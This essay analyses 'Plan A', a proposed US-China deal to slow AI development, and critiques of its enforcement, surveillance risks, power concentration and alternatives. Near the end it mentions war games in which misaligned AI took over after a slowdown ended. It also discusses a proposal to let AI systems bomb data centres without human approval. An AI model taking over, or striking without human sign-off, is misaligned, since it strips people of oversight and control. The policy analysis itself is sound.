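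A comment on the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* explains why this might happen. Any group powerful enough to carry out Plan A could instead choose a slightly different plan that kept power for itself. For example, the US and China need to see each other's training logs, but neither needs the public to see them. They could quietly remove public access and keep the rest of the deal.

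One of the plan's authors replied that governments could turn authoritarian under the alternatives too, and that Plan A at least puts AI in more hands. In the story, countries other than the US and China own about 45% of the world's computing power by 2040. Some have American or Chinese data centres on their territory, which they could threaten to seize. But Alexander describes these countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says their participation isn't strictly necessary. Giving them a formal vote and their own copies of the logs would make a secret bargain between Washington and Beijing much harder.

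### A faster race if the deal collapses

If one country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its new data centres. The chips in these centres would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival country. As a cruder backup, the US might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. Kokotajlo isn't committed to those two countries and thinks others would volunteer in return for money or influence. Each side would keep the computing power it had before the deal.

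Tom Davidson doubts that governments would go through with Plan A. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates while filling the city with dry wood. In Plan A's scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase is estimated to make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a 100-fold increase would make it about 25 times (5²) faster.

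| If the deal collapsed in | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25-fold | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | About 600-fold | About 15 hours |

The 2040 figure is probably too extreme, because some steps take a fixed amount of time however many chips a developer has. If one essential experiment takes a week, the explosion can't finish in a day. Even so, two weeks is far too short for a legislature to act or a court to decide an ordinary case, so the threat to destroy data centres would be the only check left.

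Davidson thinks the threat of retaliation could fail if inspectors take days to notice a violation, or if the country that broke the deal has disabled the shutdown system and sent troops to guard its data centres. The other country might also decide that retaliating would do it too much harm. Plan A needs each side to be willing to fire despite enormous damage to its own economy, unlike nuclear deterrence, which works when both sides are afraid to fire. Robots could quickly rebuild the chip factories, so retaliation would have to destroy the robots and factories too.

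A Chinese leader who caught the US cheating would be even less likely to retaliate because the effect on relative power gives China a strong reason not to. In the story, the US has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. If all countries lost everything they had built under the deal, the US would have 80% and China 8%. China would go from a little over half of America's computing power to a tenth of it.

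Spreading AI more widely also makes enforcement harder. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centres might be within America's reach and others within China's. The US then couldn't stop a European intelligence explosion without China's help, and China might prefer to join it.

Kokotajlo replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that retaliation should be expensive, because otherwise governments would threaten it over tariffs. He added that if governments weren't frightened enough to destroy the data centres, the danger would probably be smaller, and the world would still have gained several years of safety research. This answer is reasonable if governments judge the danger correctly, but Kokotajlo's biggest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. The answer is also less convincing for power concentration, since a government might accept a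 rival's intelligence explosion in return for a share of the power.

Plan A could make an intelligence explosion faster, but how much danger this adds depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Forethought points out that if extinction were already 99% likely, a faster explosion could hardly make things worse. If the risk were 10%, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A could add a lot of danger.

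Davidson leans towards the opposite approach of stopping the growth in chips and letting software improve slowly. If the slowdown collapsed, there would then be no new stock of chips for anyone to use. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but prefers chip growth because people can destroy hardware but can't erase an algorithm. Extra chips would also let developers use safer methods that need more computing power.

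The choice affects who has power as well as how safe the deal is. Freezing the number of chips would preserve America's present advantage, while Plan A lets China and other countries narrow the gap. Davidson sees China's gain as a drawback because he thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. Someone more afraid of American domination would see it as a benefit.

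He also suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but it would remove the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm. It would also give enormous power to anyone who could tamper with the detector.

### Bargaining without rules

*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how countries could destroy each other's data centres but not how they should settle disagreements, such as the argument between the president and Xi in the story. International agreements usually replace threats with a procedure. The World Trade Organization, for instance, was designed to settle disputes by rules instead of raw power. The essay suggests that without such rules, Plan A could lead to repeated standoffs like the Cuban missile crisis.

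A co-author replied that they had debated how much structure to include, that even an unstructured deal would improve on the present situation, and that they would welcome a better procedure. An unstructured deal may be the most that two rival powers would accept at first, but the lack of structure is a serious gap in a plan for spreading power. Small countries have little influence when two presidents threaten each other, and would have somewhat more if a panel had to hear evidence and publish its reasons.

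Threats are more dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts may disagree about whether a line of AI research is about to cause an intelligence explosion. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that a country could use the destruction system for unrelated reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' supply. The estimates of computing power in Davidson's post point the other way for 2040, but on either argument, carrying out the threat would seldom harm both sides equally.

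The two governments would also have to agree on how many chips and robots each may have, and there is no obvious fair division. The US would get about 19% of their combined computing power if they divided it by population, but about 91% if they divided it by what each had before the deal. In the story, it has about 64% in 2040. Each government could defend the formula that suited it, and because the caps affect military strength, each could see the other's gain as its own loss. Kokotajlo has no strong opinion on the exact terms, but he expects the US to give up its advantage in algorithms and keep more computing power than China, with other concessions making up the difference.

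China might not want a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that China leads the US in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, so its leaders may not think a few months' delay in AI threatens them. The author who replied accepted that this would weaken China's reasons to join, but said it would strengthen America's.

### Surveillance and the power of governments

The network equipment that checks for illegal training could also let a government read what people ask AI systems. *Is it Actually a Deal?* finds that under Plan A, only computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide would come with a guarantee that nobody will store users' conversations. The equivalent of another 100 million chips would have a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. Once businesses and political campaigns use AI for nearly everything, a government with access to those conversations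 could learn almost anything about its opponents.

The same author replied that the plan would still work if it allowed much more private computing and dropped its ban on open-weight models. If that is right, any government adopting Plan A should seriously consider both changes, despite the added risk of misuse.

Krier's broader objection is that Plan A focuses on the danger from companies while giving the state the tools for repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the government can already see inside data centres if it wants to, and that the president can already hijack a company or block its models. It adds that Plan A would let the public see the information too. Anthropic's experience in June supports the claim about existing powers. But a permanent system of network taps and shutdown codes would make those powers faster and easier to use, and one of the authors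 later conceded that deeper government involvement could be a downside.

Krier also calls the plan central planning by an elite. Plan A points out that private companies would still build AI, and that tradable permits are a fairly market-friendly way to limit it. The label seems too strong, although governments would decide how much the whole AI economy could grow and what research to allow companies to do.

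In *Selective optimism*, Richard Ngo argues that domestic politics may shape AI policy more than the race with China does. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and now thinks the story was wrong to assume that America couldn't regulate AI until China did the same. The story is also selectively optimistic in having the group of countries that runs the deal make consistently wise decisions. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that it's unclear whether the authors predict this or merely hope for it.

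### Alternatives to Plan A

The authors also wrote short scenarios for four other plans, which range from an unrestricted race to a shutdown.

| Plan | What the US does | Likely effect on power |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets companies race | A few companies, or the president who controls them, get far stronger AI than anyone else |
| C | Slows down by a few months, but not enough to lose its lead over China | The same companies stay ahead, and regulators get slightly more time |
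| B | Does the same, but also sabotages Chinese AI | Armed forces and spy agencies gain influence, and war becomes more likely |
| A | Agrees with China on slower, open development | More companies and countries reach the frontier, but two governments dominate enforcement |
| S | Agrees with other countries to stop creating new models | Today's distribution of power changes more slowly, but the ban needs lasting enforcement |

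Kokotajlo accepts that Plan S, a shutdown, might prevent power concentration better than Plan A and would avoid most of the social upheaval, though he expects existing models alone to cause changes as large as the internet's over 20 years. His main objection is that a shutdown wouldn't last. A new president could end it before researchers learned to build AI safely, and no open project would be ahead of a hidden one. He might support Plan S instead if stable agreements could last for decades.

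Two of the war games show that a slowdown can fail if the extra time isn't used well. The players restricted computing power without making research transparent, and little alignment research got done. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Plan A's expert-level AI systems and open research should make the time more productive, but they also make the agreement more complicated and give governments more to disagree about.

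Since publishing the story, Kokotajlo has come to prefer that the US regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that China would take an American proposal more seriously if the US had already made real sacrifices. He also considers it risky to wait for a deal, because he thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the story's agreement begins. Slowing first would help China catch up a little, so he would start negotiating at the same time.

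Starting with domestic law would also give Congress and the courts more influence over the result. A president can make many international agreements without the Senate's consent, and the next president can abandon them, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal. A domestic law has to pass Congress, and courts can review how officials use it. Congress could require public training logs before negotiations with Beijing began, making it harder for the two governments to drop the requirement later.
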